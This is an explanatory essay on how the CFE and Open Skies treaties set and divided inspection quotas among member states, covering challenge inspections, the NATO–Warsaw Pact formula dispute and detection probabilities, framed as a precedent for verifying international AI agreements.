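# Inspection quotas in the CFE and Open Skies treaties, and their use for verifying AI agreements

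## How states inspect one another without an international inspectorate

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 are arms control agreements from the end of the Cold War. Under them, some thirty states checked on one another directly, by sending their own officers to each other's bases or by flying aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. Neither treaty created an international inspectorate. Each set how many visits or flights a state had to accept, and the members divided the right to make them. An agreement on artificial intelligence among many states would also have to settle who does the checking, and these treaties are a detailed example of states doing it themselves.

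### The two treaties

Sixteen NATO states and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, after twenty months of talks in Vienna. The treaty capped five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals, known as treaty-limited equipment. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These limits were meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive impossible. By the time the treaty entered into force in 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved, and the membership later stood at 30. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 weapons, though other estimates start at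 50,000. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced that they would suspend the treaty. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) notes that suspension does not terminate the treaty, and in principle the members could apply it again.

The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory, to make military activity more visible and to help monitor other arms control agreements. It does not itself limit weapons. Governments signed it on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that at its peak the treaty had 34 members across Europe, North America and northern Asia. The United States left in November 2020 (Rammer 2021, *Russia Officially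 Leaves Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia followed in December 2021. The other 32 members pledged to carry on.

### Whose inspectors

Verification means establishing whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments have used two main arrangements for on-site verification. The first is an inspectorate, a standing international body with its own inspectors, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The IAEA made 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997, according to a former agency official writing in *On-site Inspections* (1999), a collection from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The second is party-on-party inspection, in which officials of one treaty member inspect another.

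In the same UNIDIR volume, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, compared inspection by the parties themselves with inspection by an international body. He associated the first with the bilateral treaties that wound down the Cold War, in which each side inspects the other and both want the same cuts. Larger groups of states, in his account, turn to an impartial and technically competent inspectorate, partly to gain confidence in the other members and partly to demonstrate their own compliance. He argued that inspectors loyal to an international organisation can create more confidence than states can by checking alone, in pairs or by region. His argument has some force, although he led such an inspectorate himself, because a government can dismiss an unwelcome finding as partisan more easily when it comes from a rival's officers than from a neutral body. CFE and Open Skies fit neither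 of his descriptions, since they combined a large membership with the inspection methods of a bilateral treaty.

A CFE inspection went roughly as follows. Each state gave the others a list of its objects of verification, meaning the regiments, air wings, depots and other units or sites that held treaty-limited equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods* describes the timetable. The inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice before its team reached the point of entry, but did not have to name the target. The team named it between one and sixteen hours after arriving, and the host then had to take the team there, normally within nine hours. If the target was on the list, the visit was a declared-site inspection and the host could not refuse. The team could also specify an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres and request a challenge inspection. The host had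 two hours to accept or refuse, and if it refused, it had to assure the inspecting state that the area held no treaty-limited equipment. A refused request did not count against the inspecting state's quota.

The inspectors worked for national agencies. The United States and the Soviet Union already had such agencies for an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New National Verification Agencies* puts their combined experience at more than 400 inspections by the time the CFE treaty was signed. Most other members had little to build on. The SIPRI research report *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) gives staffs of 140 for the new French unit and 270 for the British one, with a long-term plan for 390 in Germany. The state that sent a team owned its findings, analysed them and decided whether to share them, even with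 its allies. It also judged whether it had found a violation and whether to take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group, the committee of all CFE members that handled questions of compliance.

### Counting the inspections

Mutual inspection is easy to organise between two states, but the number of pairs grows quickly as more states join. Among n states there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, which means 1 pair for two states, 231 for the 22 CFE signatories and 435 for thirty states. If every state inspected every other once a year, there would be two inspections per pair, or 462 a year for the CFE signatories and 870 for thirty states. An inspectorate has one relationship with each member, so a treaty with 22 members would involve only 22.

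An every-pair scheme would also require each state to host the same number of inspections, n−1, regardless of the size of its forces. The lists that Koulik and Kokoski reproduce from February 1991 show 910 objects of verification for the Soviet Union, 2 for Luxembourg and none for Iceland. With 21 inspections a year in each state, inspectors would have had nothing to inspect in Iceland, and would have seen each of Luxembourg's units about ten times and at most one Soviet unit in 43.

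The CFE and Open Skies treaties both limit the total number of inspections with a passive quota, the number of inspections or observation flights that a state must accept in a given period. If the members must accept p₁, p₂, …, pₙ inspections a year, the annual total cannot exceed p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, however many members want to inspect. A new member raises that limit only by its own quota. If every member instead inspected every other member once a year, a thirty-first member would add 60 inspections, because it would inspect thirty states and be inspected by the same thirty.

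Negotiators can base p, the number of inspections or flights a state must accept each year, on whatever they think matters. The CFE treaty set it as a percentage of a state's objects of verification. Open Skies gave states individual quotas, such as 12 flights a year over Germany and 42 over the United States, according to NTI.

A percentage cap ties the number of inspections to the number of objects of verification rather than the number of states. This doesn't necessarily make the total smaller. The signatories listed 3,406 objects between them, so at CFE's long-run rate of 15 per cent a year they would have had to accept about 511 inspections, more than the 462 needed for each of the 22 members to inspect every other once a year. But the break-up of the Soviet Union and of Czechoslovakia raised the membership to 30, which would have pushed the total under that every-pair scheme to 870,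 even with no more tanks in Europe than before. Under a percentage rule, dividing an army among several new states leaves the total about the same.

When the number of inspections a state must accept depends on how many weapons it holds, nothing guarantees that every state can visit every other. Hungary had 58 objects of verification, so at the long-run rate it would have had to accept about nine inspections a year, and NATO alone had sixteen members. Inspections therefore have to be allocated, and both treaties do this with a second quota, the active quota, which is the number of inspections or flights a state may conduct in a given period. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the official text, provides that a state's total active quota may not exceed its total passive quota.

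Under CFE, the members of each alliance decided among themselves how to divide the active quotas. Under Open Skies, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a committee of all the members, divided them each year. The treaties also use the phrase "group of States Parties" differently. In CFE it means one of the two fixed sets of members matching NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, the drafters chose this wording because the end of the Warsaw Pact was already in sight and they could no longer refer to alliances. In Open Skies the phrase means any two or more members that choose to pool their quotas.

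### Three designs in the CFE talks

Politicians and experts discussed three arrangements for inspections during the CFE Treaty negotiations in Vienna, which Koulik and Kokoski summarise. Under the first, a bloc-to-bloc system, NATO and the Warsaw Pact would each have had a verification body, to which national or multinational inspection teams would have answered. Under the second, a multilateral agency would have coordinated inspections as part of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of 34 states that also included Europe's neutral countries. The signatories chose the third, national inspections within a bloc framework. Individual countries sent the teams and judged the results, while the division into two alliances governed how many inspections each side could make of the other.

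Koulik and Kokoski record this choice but not the negotiators' reasons for it, so any explanation must rely on other events at the time.

A purely bloc-to-bloc system would have needed two working alliances, and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. It never developed any joint management of verification, and early in 1991 some of its members were seeking to cooperate with NATO instead. Some NATO members also resisted central control. In December 1989 US Secretary of State James Baker proposed a NATO verification staff that would coordinate inspections and help member governments, while leaving verification a national responsibility. Several allies rejected even that. Koulik and Kokoski report that they mainly worried that American views would dominate, because the United States had the most experience of verifying arms control treaties. Governments that would not accept an advisory staff were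 unlikely to put their inspectors under an alliance's command.

The evidence on the CSCE agency is more limited, but the finished treaty does show that governments wanted to keep close control over the decision to inspect. A state could notify another directly of a challenge inspection, without going through an international body or having to justify the request. Koulik and Kokoski connect this procedure with the importance of such inspections to national security. Many NATO governments were reluctant to show detailed inspection plans even to their allies, and an agency with neutral members would have had to see such plans to coordinate them.

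Doing away with the blocs altogether would also have been awkward, because the ceilings on weapons applied to each alliance as a whole and, as IFSH notes, almost every basic provision of the treaty related to the two groups. But Koulik and Kokoski expected the compromise to require more money and manpower, since every country had to analyse its own data and could keep the results to itself.

### Why smaller states wanted a right of their own

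The CFE negotiators tried, among other things, to give every state an equal right to take part in verification. This mattered more to most signatories than to the United States and the Soviet Union because, according to Koulik and Kokoski, those two were the only parties with their own imaging satellites in 1991. CFE allowed states to monitor compliance with their own satellites and other intelligence systems, known as national technical means, and forbade members to interfere with them.

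States differed widely in what they could see by satellite. Under good conditions, the best American and Soviet satellites could resolve details nearly as small as 10 centimetres, enough to identify every type of weapon the treaty limited if it stood in the open. Other states could buy images from the French commercial satellite SPOT, in which each pixel covered a square ten metres on a side. These images could show a road or a large building, but not whether the vehicles beside it were tanks. Smaller states could also use listening equipment, which was cheap, and countries with satellites were known to share some of what they gathered. But a state that relied on an ally saw only what the ally chose to share, and the former members of the Warsaw Pact had usually relied on the Soviet Union, whose army now worried them.

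Allies could also disagree about what was worth looking for. Western experts were coming to believe that cheating became militarily significant when a state exceeded the treaty's limits by 20 to 30 per cent. But cheating that would not endanger NATO as a whole might still threaten Norway or Turkey if it was concentrated near their borders, according to a 1990 article in *Arms Control Today* quoted by Koulik and Kokoski. The United States might reasonably have let such a case pass. Because Norway had its own right to inspect, it could send a team without first persuading anyone else that the matter was serious.

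A few inspections could not show that a whole army was complying. Koulik and Kokoski calculated that if one in ten objects of verification held too much equipment, five random inspections would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and a 99 per cent chance would require about forty. A small state could use its inspections to settle a particular suspicion, but it depended on other countries' results for general assurance. Early in 1991, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland pressed for an arrangement under which all parties would share what their inspectors found. Western governments responded cautiously and would consider only ad hoc cooperation.

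Overflights could narrow the gap further. Koulik and Kokoski expected them to be of much greater relative value to the twenty CFE signatories without satellites than to the two with them. The CFE Treaty left overflights to later talks. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, required that the sensors on observation aircraft be commercially available to all members, and the text published by the Government of Canada limits cameras to a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres.

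## The CFE Treaty: how many inspections each state had to accept

The CFE Treaty's quota rules are in the second section of an annex, the *Protocol on Inspection*. Taking a percentage of a state's objects of verification was simple, but it was harder to decide what to count, how to treat troops based in another country, and how much inspectors could see on site.

### What counted as an object of verification

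The usual object of verification was a brigade, regiment or air force wing that held treaty-limited equipment. An independent battalion or squadron also counted, as did a battalion based apart from its parent brigade. Storage sites, repair units, training schools and military airfields counted if they regularly held such equipment. To count, a school needed at least 30 treaty-limited weapons, or more than 12 in a single category, and an airfield needed at least six combat aircraft or helicopters flying from it regularly.

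Some weapons fell outside the list. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* gives the example of naval infantry, whose tanks counted towards the treaty's ceilings but whose units were not objects of verification. Other states could see those tanks only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. A government could also count battalions as part of their brigade if they were within 15 kilometres of its headquarters or of one another. A brigade with three nearby battalions could therefore be listed as one object or as several, which gave governments some control over the size of their quotas.

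A declared site could contain several objects of verification. If three regiments shared a base, the base was one site with three objects. Each inspection covered one object, and the team could go anywhere on the base except the areas that belonged exclusively to the other two regiments. The team had to use a second inspection to see a second regiment.

### The percentages

A state's passive quota was 20 per cent of its objects of verification in the first 120 days after the treaty entered into force. It fell to 10 per cent a year for the next three years, returned to 20 per cent for another 120 days, and was 15 per cent a year after that.

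The *Article-by-Article Analysis*, written by US officials, explains why the quota changed. The first 20 per cent period let governments quickly check the lists of forces they had just exchanged. Over the next three years, states had to destroy or convert the weapons above their limits. Other members could inspect this work without any quota, and the host could not refuse them, so they needed fewer ordinary inspections. The second 20 per cent period let them check that each state had made its cuts. After that, there were no more reductions to inspect and members relied more on ordinary inspections, so the quota settled above the 10 per cent of the reduction years.

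The opening period's quota of 20 per cent in 120 days allowed inspections at about six times the daily rate of 10 per cent in a year. The quotas for the first three periods add up to 70 per cent of a state's objects (20 + 3 × 10 + 20). Inspectors could have visited up to that share within about 44 months if the list had stayed the same and they had never inspected the same object twice. At the long-run rate of 15 per cent a year, seeing every object once would take nearly seven years.

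The February 1991 lists in Koulik and Kokoski produce the following passive quotas for the Soviet Union, Italy and Luxembourg.

| Period | Percentage of objects | Soviet Union (910 objects) | Italy (190 objects) | Luxembourg (2 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 182 | 38 | 1 |
| Each of the three reduction years | 10% | 91 | 19 | 1 |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 182 | 38 | 1 |
| Each year afterwards | 15% | 136 | 28 | 1 |

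The long-run figures for the Soviet Union and Italy are 136.5 and 28.5 before rounding. The negotiators did not specify how to round, but US officials argued for rounding down. A state with 104 objects would have a calculated quota of 20.8 in the first period. The protocol obliged it to accept a number of inspections "not to exceed" its quota, so a twenty-first inspection would exceed the quota.

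In every period, the percentages gave Luxembourg less than one inspection, so rounding down would have left it with none. The protocol prevented this by requiring every state to accept at least one inspection of its objects each year. Without that minimum, a state with six or fewer objects would not have had to accept any inspections at the 15 per cent rate. With it, Luxembourg had to open half of its objects to inspection every year, a much higher proportion than Italy or the Soviet Union.

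The *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes exceptions for states that had no objects of verification or no territory in the treaty's Atlantic-to-Urals zone. Iceland had no objects, so other states could not make declared-site inspections of its forces. Because it had territory in the zone, it still came under a separate minimum of one challenge inspection a year. The United States and Canada had 169 and 13 objects in Europe, which gave them quotas of 33 and 2 for the first 120 days, but they had no territory in the zone and therefore no challenge quota.

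Under the protocol, no state had to accept more than half of its quota from the same country in a calendar year, so one country could carry out at most 14 of Italy's 28 annual inspections. Most states never had to host more than two inspection teams at once. The limit could be higher only for states that had to accept more than 100 inspections in a period. US officials expected this group to include the Soviet Union and possibly Germany.

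The Soviet quota never took effect, because the Soviet Union no longer existed when states began to carry out the treaty. *The Treaty and the Mission* reports that 29 states did so in July 1992.

### Challenge inspections

Until the end of the second 120-day period, a state's quota for challenge inspections was 15 per cent of the number of declared-site inspections it had to accept on its territory. After that it was 23 per cent. If the Soviet Union and Italy had kept all their objects on their own territory and hosted no foreign units, the Soviet Union's challenge quota would have been 27 in the first 120 days and 31 a year in the long run. Italy's would have been 5 and then 6.

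Challenge inspections counted against the declared-site quota. Italy had to accept 38 inspections in the first period, of which up to 5 could be challenge inspections. Each inspection of an undeclared area therefore left one fewer for listed units.

The protocol obliged states to accept challenge inspections up to the quota, but also gave them the right to refuse. US officials reconciled the two provisions by treating the quota as the most challenge inspections a state could be expected to accept. In their reading, a state acting in good faith had to accept at least one request a year, and one that consistently refused could be accused of bad faith. The protocol attached no penalty to a refusal.

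Because a refused request used up no quota, the inspecting team could immediately name another undeclared area or a declared site. A host could also agree to an inspection and then delay access to parts of the area, but after four hours the team could cancel. If the area held treaty-limited equipment belonging to internal security forces, a host that refused the inspection still had to let the team see that equipment.

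A state hiding tanks in a forest could use its right of refusal to keep inspectors away. But the other government, if it had satellites, would then know where to point them. Koulik and Kokoski expected challenge inspections to be the most important kind because states would request them when they had seen something suspicious. They report that many experts had wanted no limit on the number of these inspections.

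### Troops stationed abroad

At the time of the US *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the United States had forces in eight other member states, and the Soviet Union still had units outside its borders. The negotiators had to decide whether inspections of such forces should count toward the quota of the country that owned them or the country where they were based.

A declared-site inspection counted against the quota of the state whose forces were inspected, so an inspection of an American brigade in Germany counted against the American quota. Because Germany still had to receive the inspectors, the protocol also capped the number of declared-site inspections on any one country's territory. The cap was calculated by applying the percentage for the period to all the objects of verification there, whoever owned them.

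US officials illustrated this with an imaginary Germany that had 300 objects of its own and hosted another 200, divided equally among four other states. In the first 120 days:

- Germany's own passive quota was 20 per cent of 300, or 60 inspections.
- The limit for German territory was 20 per cent of 500, or 100 inspections.
- Each of the four foreign forces had 50 of the 500 objects, or a tenth, so it could receive at most a tenth of the 100 inspections, which is 10.

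Germany would have to host all 100 inspections only if inspectors used all 60 for German units and all 10 for each of the foreign forces. The one-tenth limit prevented an inspecting state from concentrating on one country's troops. Without it, the Soviet Union could have used all its inspections in Germany on American units.

The territorial limit also protected a country with many troops abroad. In another of the US examples, the Soviet Union has 500 objects, 400 of them at home. Its quota for the first period is 100 inspections, but no more than 80 can take place on Soviet territory. To use the other 20, inspectors have to visit Soviet units in other countries.

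Challenge inspections counted against the country whose territory was inspected, even if the inspectors had come to look at an American building, because the team named an area and not a unit. In the German example, the challenge quota would be 15 per cent of 100, or 15 inspections, and each would use up one of Germany's own 60. Koulik and Kokoski report that a few days before the signing, participants still expected a challenge inspection to cover up to 100 square kilometres. In Germany, an area of that size could have included the facilities of several countries, and inspecting them might have used up too much of the German quota. The final text set the limit at 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart.

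At a base used only by foreign troops, those troops' government took over the host's rights and duties. Every state could strike names from another's list of inspectors. If Germany accepted a Soviet inspector whom the United States had rejected, he could enter Germany, but the Americans could turn him away from a base there that only their troops used.

### The dispute over the formula

NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued at length over how to calculate the passive quota. NATO wanted it to depend on a country's area and the amount of equipment there. Houser (1990), in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, reproduced the formula from NATO's draft of April 1990, which measured the quota in days of inspection. Written as an equation, it was

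D = 3 + A/100 + G/300 + S/50,000

where D is the number of inspection days a year, A the number of combat aircraft and helicopters, G the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces, and S the state's area in square kilometres within the treaty's zone. A country with 600 aircraft and helicopters, 6,000 ground weapons and 300,000 square kilometres would have owed 3 + 6 + 20 + 6 = 35 days. The draft counted all the weapons based in a country, including those of its allies, so Germany would have owed days for American and British tanks.

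The Warsaw Pact preferred to count military units, storage sites and training camps. Its representatives complained that NATO's formula would give the West 900 inspection days a year and the East only 400. Koulik and Kokoski cite independent estimates that showed a similar imbalance, with about 800 inspections a year at Warsaw Pact facilities and 350 at NATO's. Soviet officers also objected to the number of inspections NATO planned for the first 120 days. Five teams, each inspecting two or three objects a day, could have made 1,200 to 1,800 inspections in the Soviet Union, which declared only 910 objects the following February.

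NATO officials replied that counting units would distort the quotas, because some states spread their weapons over many sites and others kept them at a few. Suppose two countries have 3,000 tanks each, one in 30 units and the other in 60. At 15 per cent a year, the first would have to accept 4 inspections and the second 9, although their tanks pose the same threat. NATO's formula would have given both countries the same number of inspection days for those tanks.

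The two sides agreed to set quotas as a percentage of objects of verification, which was close to the Warsaw Pact's approach, and NATO got higher percentages in return. Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet delegation, had said that inspecting 7 or 8 per cent of objects would be enough. To meet NATO's concerns, he offered up to 15 per cent for the initial check, 10 per cent during reductions, 15 per cent for the check afterwards and up to 10 per cent a year after that. The treaty's figures of 20, 10, 20 and 15 per cent exceeded his offer in every period except the reductions. In the autumn of 1990, the Soviet side also assured the United States that inspectors could look at everything adjoining an object of verification except another such object, which made each inspection more useful.

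The choice of what to count had a large effect on how many inspections each side had to accept. The lists of February 1991 show 1,899 objects for NATO and 1,507 for the former Warsaw Pact, so at 15 per cent a year NATO's members would have had to accept about 285 inspections and the eastern states about 226. Under NATO's proposal, the independent estimates showed the East receiving more than twice as many as the West. Part of the change is due to German unification in October 1990, which moved East Germany to NATO's side.

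NATO's objection about uneven units still applied to the final formula, but it matters less than the example of the two countries suggests. A country with fewer, larger units receives fewer visits, but inspectors see more weapons on each visit. For example, an inspector sees twice as many tanks at a unit of 100 as at a unit of 50.

### An inspection from notice to report

An inspection began with a 36-hour notice that listed the inspectors, the point of entry, and how many hours after arrival the team would choose its first site. Each declared site had its own designated points of entry, so the host could narrow down the possible targets before the team named one. The host had three hours to acknowledge the notice and sent copies to all the other members, so every member government knew an inspection was coming.

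The team had up to nine inspectors, who could split into three smaller groups. Some inspectors could come from other member states, but the country that requested the inspection remained responsible. It paid for travel to and from the point of entry, while the host provided meals, lodging and transport. Escorts met the team on arrival and examined its equipment. Inspectors had the right to bring cameras, binoculars, night-vision devices, tape measures and laptop computers, but needed the host's approval for anything else.

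Once the team had named a declared site, the host could take up to six hours to prepare it. The host had to get the team there within nine hours, or fifteen in mountainous country. At the site, the inspectors received a diagram showing which areas belonged to which unit and had half an hour to choose the object to inspect. The escorts then briefed them for up to an hour on the weapons present and their locations.

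The host could drive some tanks off the site in six hours, but the briefing made this risky. If the number of weapons differed from the host's latest declaration, the escorts had to explain the difference and give the temporary location of anything missing. If more than 15 per cent of the weapons were away, the team could inspect that location next. If the site held over 15 per cent more weapons than declared, the team could go to the place the extra weapons had supposedly come from.

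Inspectors could travel on foot, by vehicle or by helicopter. The host supplied and flew the helicopter, which had to carry at least two inspectors and give them an unobstructed view of the ground. Flights could total up to an hour. The host did not have to provide a helicopter at sites smaller than 20 square kilometres.

A team could spend up to 48 hours at a declared site and up to 24 hours in an area under challenge inspection. Its total stay in the country was limited to 48 hours for the first inspection plus 36 for each further one, up to a maximum of ten days. A team carrying out four inspections could therefore stay for six and a half days. US officials said this formula was meant to keep teams from prolonging their visits for purposes unrelated to inspection.

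Before leaving the site, the team wrote a factual report in a standard format, listing the number and types of weapons it had seen. The escorts had an hour to add comments and countersign. Each side kept a copy, and another normally went to the Joint Consultative Group. If the two sides could not settle a factual question on the spot, the inspectors recorded it as an ambiguity, with any photographs they had.

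This procedure let a team record a disagreement without the host's consent. *Declared Site Access*, an account of the first inspections under the treaty, describes an argument between an American officer, Jan Karcz, and a Russian named Pavlenko. Karcz said the Russians' definition of a declared site differed from the one the negotiators had agreed on, and he wanted to record this as an ambiguity. He reminded Pavlenko that the inspectors wrote the report and that the escorts could decide only how to respond. The Russian interpretation caused further problems during the first 120 days, so recording a dispute did not by itself resolve it.

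### Protecting secrets

Inspectors needed to count weapons and identify their types, but armies did not want foreign officers to see many of the other things on their bases. Koulik and Kokoski suggest that worries about spying may have contributed to the decision to give inspectors only simple equipment and to exclude permanent observation posts.

The host could designate any piece of equipment, building or location as a sensitive point and delay, limit or refuse access to it. A US official quoted by Koulik and Kokoski mentioned communications facilities and national command centres as likely examples. Escorts could also cover individual items and forbid photographs of sensitive points. Hosts were to keep the number and extent of these points as limited as possible, but the protocol set no maximum.

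Under another rule, inspectors could not insist on entering a building or room whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. A tank or combat aircraft cannot fit through such a door, so the host could keep offices and communications rooms closed without creating a hiding place for tanks. The rule worked less well for mortars, which counted as artillery from a calibre of 100 millimetres and are small enough to fit through. Escorts could similarly deny access to containers measuring less than two metres in any dimension.

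When inspectors were denied access to a sensitive point, a covered object or a small container, the escorts had to declare whether it held any of the weapons the inspectors were there to count and, if so, how many and of what type. They then had to display or declare those weapons and take steps to satisfy the team that there were no more. Inspectors could look into hardened aircraft shelters from outside and, if the escorts would not let them enter, could ask for the aircraft to be brought out.

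The inspecting state had weaker protection when the escorts declared that a sensitive point held no treaty-limited weapons. NATO's April 1990 draft, as Houser reproduced it, would have required the host to take steps to satisfy the inspectors that this was true. The final protocol has no such requirement. A team that doubted the declaration could record an ambiguity in its report, and its government could take the question to the Joint Consultative Group.

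## The CFE Treaty: how each alliance divided the right to inspect

The passive quotas set how many inspections each state had to accept, but not which states would carry them out. Under paragraph 24 in Section II of the *Protocol on Inspection*, every state had the right to inspect every other, and each group of States Parties was solely responsible for dividing the inspections among its members. NATO and the Warsaw Pact states could divide them however they liked, within two limits. No state had to accept more than half of its passive quota from the same country in a calendar year, and no state could inspect a member of its own group more than five times a year.

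### The 50 per cent limit

Paragraph 23 barred any one country from using more than half of a state's quota. This mainly restricted the Soviet Union, which had about 60 per cent of its group's objects of verification and would have received about 60 per cent of the inspections if the Warsaw Pact states had divided them by size. Because the limit applied to each NATO member's quota, the Soviet Union could use no more than half of the total. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, it claimed 50 per cent of its group's active quota for the first 120 days. Based on the lists of February 1991, NATO's members had to accept about 380 inspections in that period, so the other five states received about 38 more than they would have under a division by size.

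The treaty did not specify how to combine the 50 per cent limit, which ran by calendar year, with the passive quotas, which ran by periods counted from the treaty's entry into force. US officials thought the Joint Consultative Group might have to work this out.

The limit also worked badly for very small quotas. Luxembourg had to accept only one inspection, so a single visit exceeded half its quota. Luxembourg still could not refuse all inspections, because the minimum of one inspection a year overrode the other limits.

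### A total without a formula

The protocol does not specify how many inspections a whole group could make. US officials write that the negotiators left this open deliberately because they could not agree on a formula. The United States in particular wanted to keep the division within NATO flexible.

NATO could make at most P − I inspections of the eastern states, where P is the sum of those states' passive quotas and I is the number of inspections they made of one another. Each inspection between eastern states used up part of the inspected state's passive quota. Governments had to give notice of their active quotas before most periods began, normally by 15 January, when nobody could know what I would be.

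NATO members dealt with this by notifying more inspections in total than the eastern states had to accept. In their view the passive quotas took precedence, so an active quota only stated how many inspections a government hoped to make. If the eastern states had to accept 301 inspections and NATO members notified 350, the eastern states could refuse any after the 301st, and some NATO governments would make fewer inspections than they had notified. Notifying too few would have been worse for NATO. If its members had notified only 250, they would have had no right to the other 51 unless they amended their notifications.

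Over-notifying protected the alliance's total but did not guarantee any member a share. A government that inspected early could use up quota its allies were counting on, so the members still had to agree on how to divide the quota.

Accounts differ on whether a state could transfer part of its active quota to another, though the disagreement matters little in practice. Koulik and Kokoski write that it could. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* finds no explicit provision for transfers, but notes that nothing prevented a state from amending its notification. Two states could therefore get the same result if one lowered its figure by five and the other raised its own by five.

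### Inspections within an alliance

The right to inspect a member of one's own group mattered most in the east, where several governments now distrusted the Soviet army. It also created a loophole, because six friendly states could inspect one another until they had used up their passive quotas and then refuse NATO's teams.

Each of the six states could inspect each of the other five up to five times a year, so Koulik and Kokoski estimate a maximum of 25 inspections per state and 150 for the group. The real maximum was lower, because most of these states would have run out of quota first. The table applies the long-run rate of 15 per cent to the lists of February 1991 and rounds each quota down.

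| State | Passive quota | Most inspections by its own group | Left for NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 136 | 25 | 111 |
| Czechoslovakia | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| Poland | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Romania | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Bulgaria | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Hungary | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 223 | 110 | 113 |

Friendly inspections could have closed four countries to NATO entirely. But the five-inspection limit would have kept most of the Soviet quota open, and Soviet forces worried NATO most.

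The treaty also prohibited the practice. Article XIV, paragraph 3, barred states from inspecting members of their own group "in order to elude the objectives of the verification regime" (official British text, FCDO 1993). US officials explain in a commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Article XIV*, that the drafters had this use of friendly inspections in mind. However, the prohibition depends on a state's purpose, and Poland could have said that it was inspecting Romania out of genuine concern. The limit of five is easier to enforce because other governments only have to count the inspections.

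NATO's members avoided the problem by agreeing not to inspect one another, according to an official US history on the Federation of American Scientists website. They also agreed that after German unification only Germany would inspect the Soviet forces still stationed in the former East Germany.

### What random inspections could find

How much the division of inspections mattered depends on what a given number of them could reveal. Koulik and Kokoski work this out with a simple model. Suppose that a fraction p of one alliance's objects of verification hold more equipment than they should. An inspection of an object chosen at random finds a violation with probability p and misses with probability 1 − p. If a country makes x inspections and chooses each target independently, the chance that they all miss is (1 − p)^x. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

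P = 1 − (1 − p)^x

Their results, rounded to the nearest per cent, are as follows, with the number of inspections along the top.

| Objects in violation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 63% | 87% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

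Koulik and Kokoski apply the model to the first 120 days, when the eastern states had to accept 301 inspections. They subtract the 45 that could be challenge inspections, which leaves 256 inspections of declared objects. With that many, NATO would almost certainly find a violation if 10 per cent of objects held too much equipment, and would have about a 92 per cent chance if only 1 per cent did.

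The model assumes that a team always recognises a violation when it visits the right place. If a team noticed the extra equipment only half the time, the 92 per cent would fall to about 72 per cent. The model also assumes that the extra weapons are at declared objects and not hidden elsewhere. Koulik and Kokoski acknowledge that equipment moves between units and that inspections within the eastern group would use up some of the quota, but they expect both to lower the figures only slightly.

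Another assumption, that inspectors choose each target independently, makes the model too pessimistic because it allows them to visit the same regiment twice. If they never repeated a visit, 256 inspections of the 1,507 eastern objects would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of 15 violations.

Treating the eastern group as a single pool also hides large differences between countries. Hungary had 58 objects and had to accept 11 inspections in the first 120 days. If one in ten of its objects were in violation, 11 random inspections would have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. For the Soviet Union, with 182 inspections, detection at the same violation rate would be almost certain. A quota set as a percentage of objects therefore gives weaker assurance about small armies, although a small army also has less to hide.

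The case in which 1 per cent of objects are in violation is the hardest to detect, but Koulik and Kokoski doubt that it could matter much militarily. To exceed its limits by 10 per cent using only 1 per cent of its objects, an alliance would have to keep about ten times the permitted number of weapons at each one. Koulik and Kokoski expect satellites or other monitoring to reveal a concentration of that size.

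A country could choose sites at random or, if it had good intelligence, send inspectors where it had seen something suspicious. Koulik and Kokoski call the second method cued sampling. They recommend using both, because intelligence can mislead and random visits provide a check on it. They also point out that a country could leave some of its quota unused to save money and show trust.

### Sharing results

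The 92 per cent figure assumes that NATO's members act together. Suppose instead that sixteen states make 16 inspections each, still 256 in total, but share no information.

| Objects in violation | One state with 16 inspections | Sixteen states sharing 256 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% |
| 20% | 97% | over 99% |

When violations are rare, a state on its own has a 15 per cent chance of finding one. The chance that at least one of the sixteen states finds one is still 92 per cent, because the alliance makes the same number of random inspections. But on average only two or three of the sixteen governments would have evidence of a violation.

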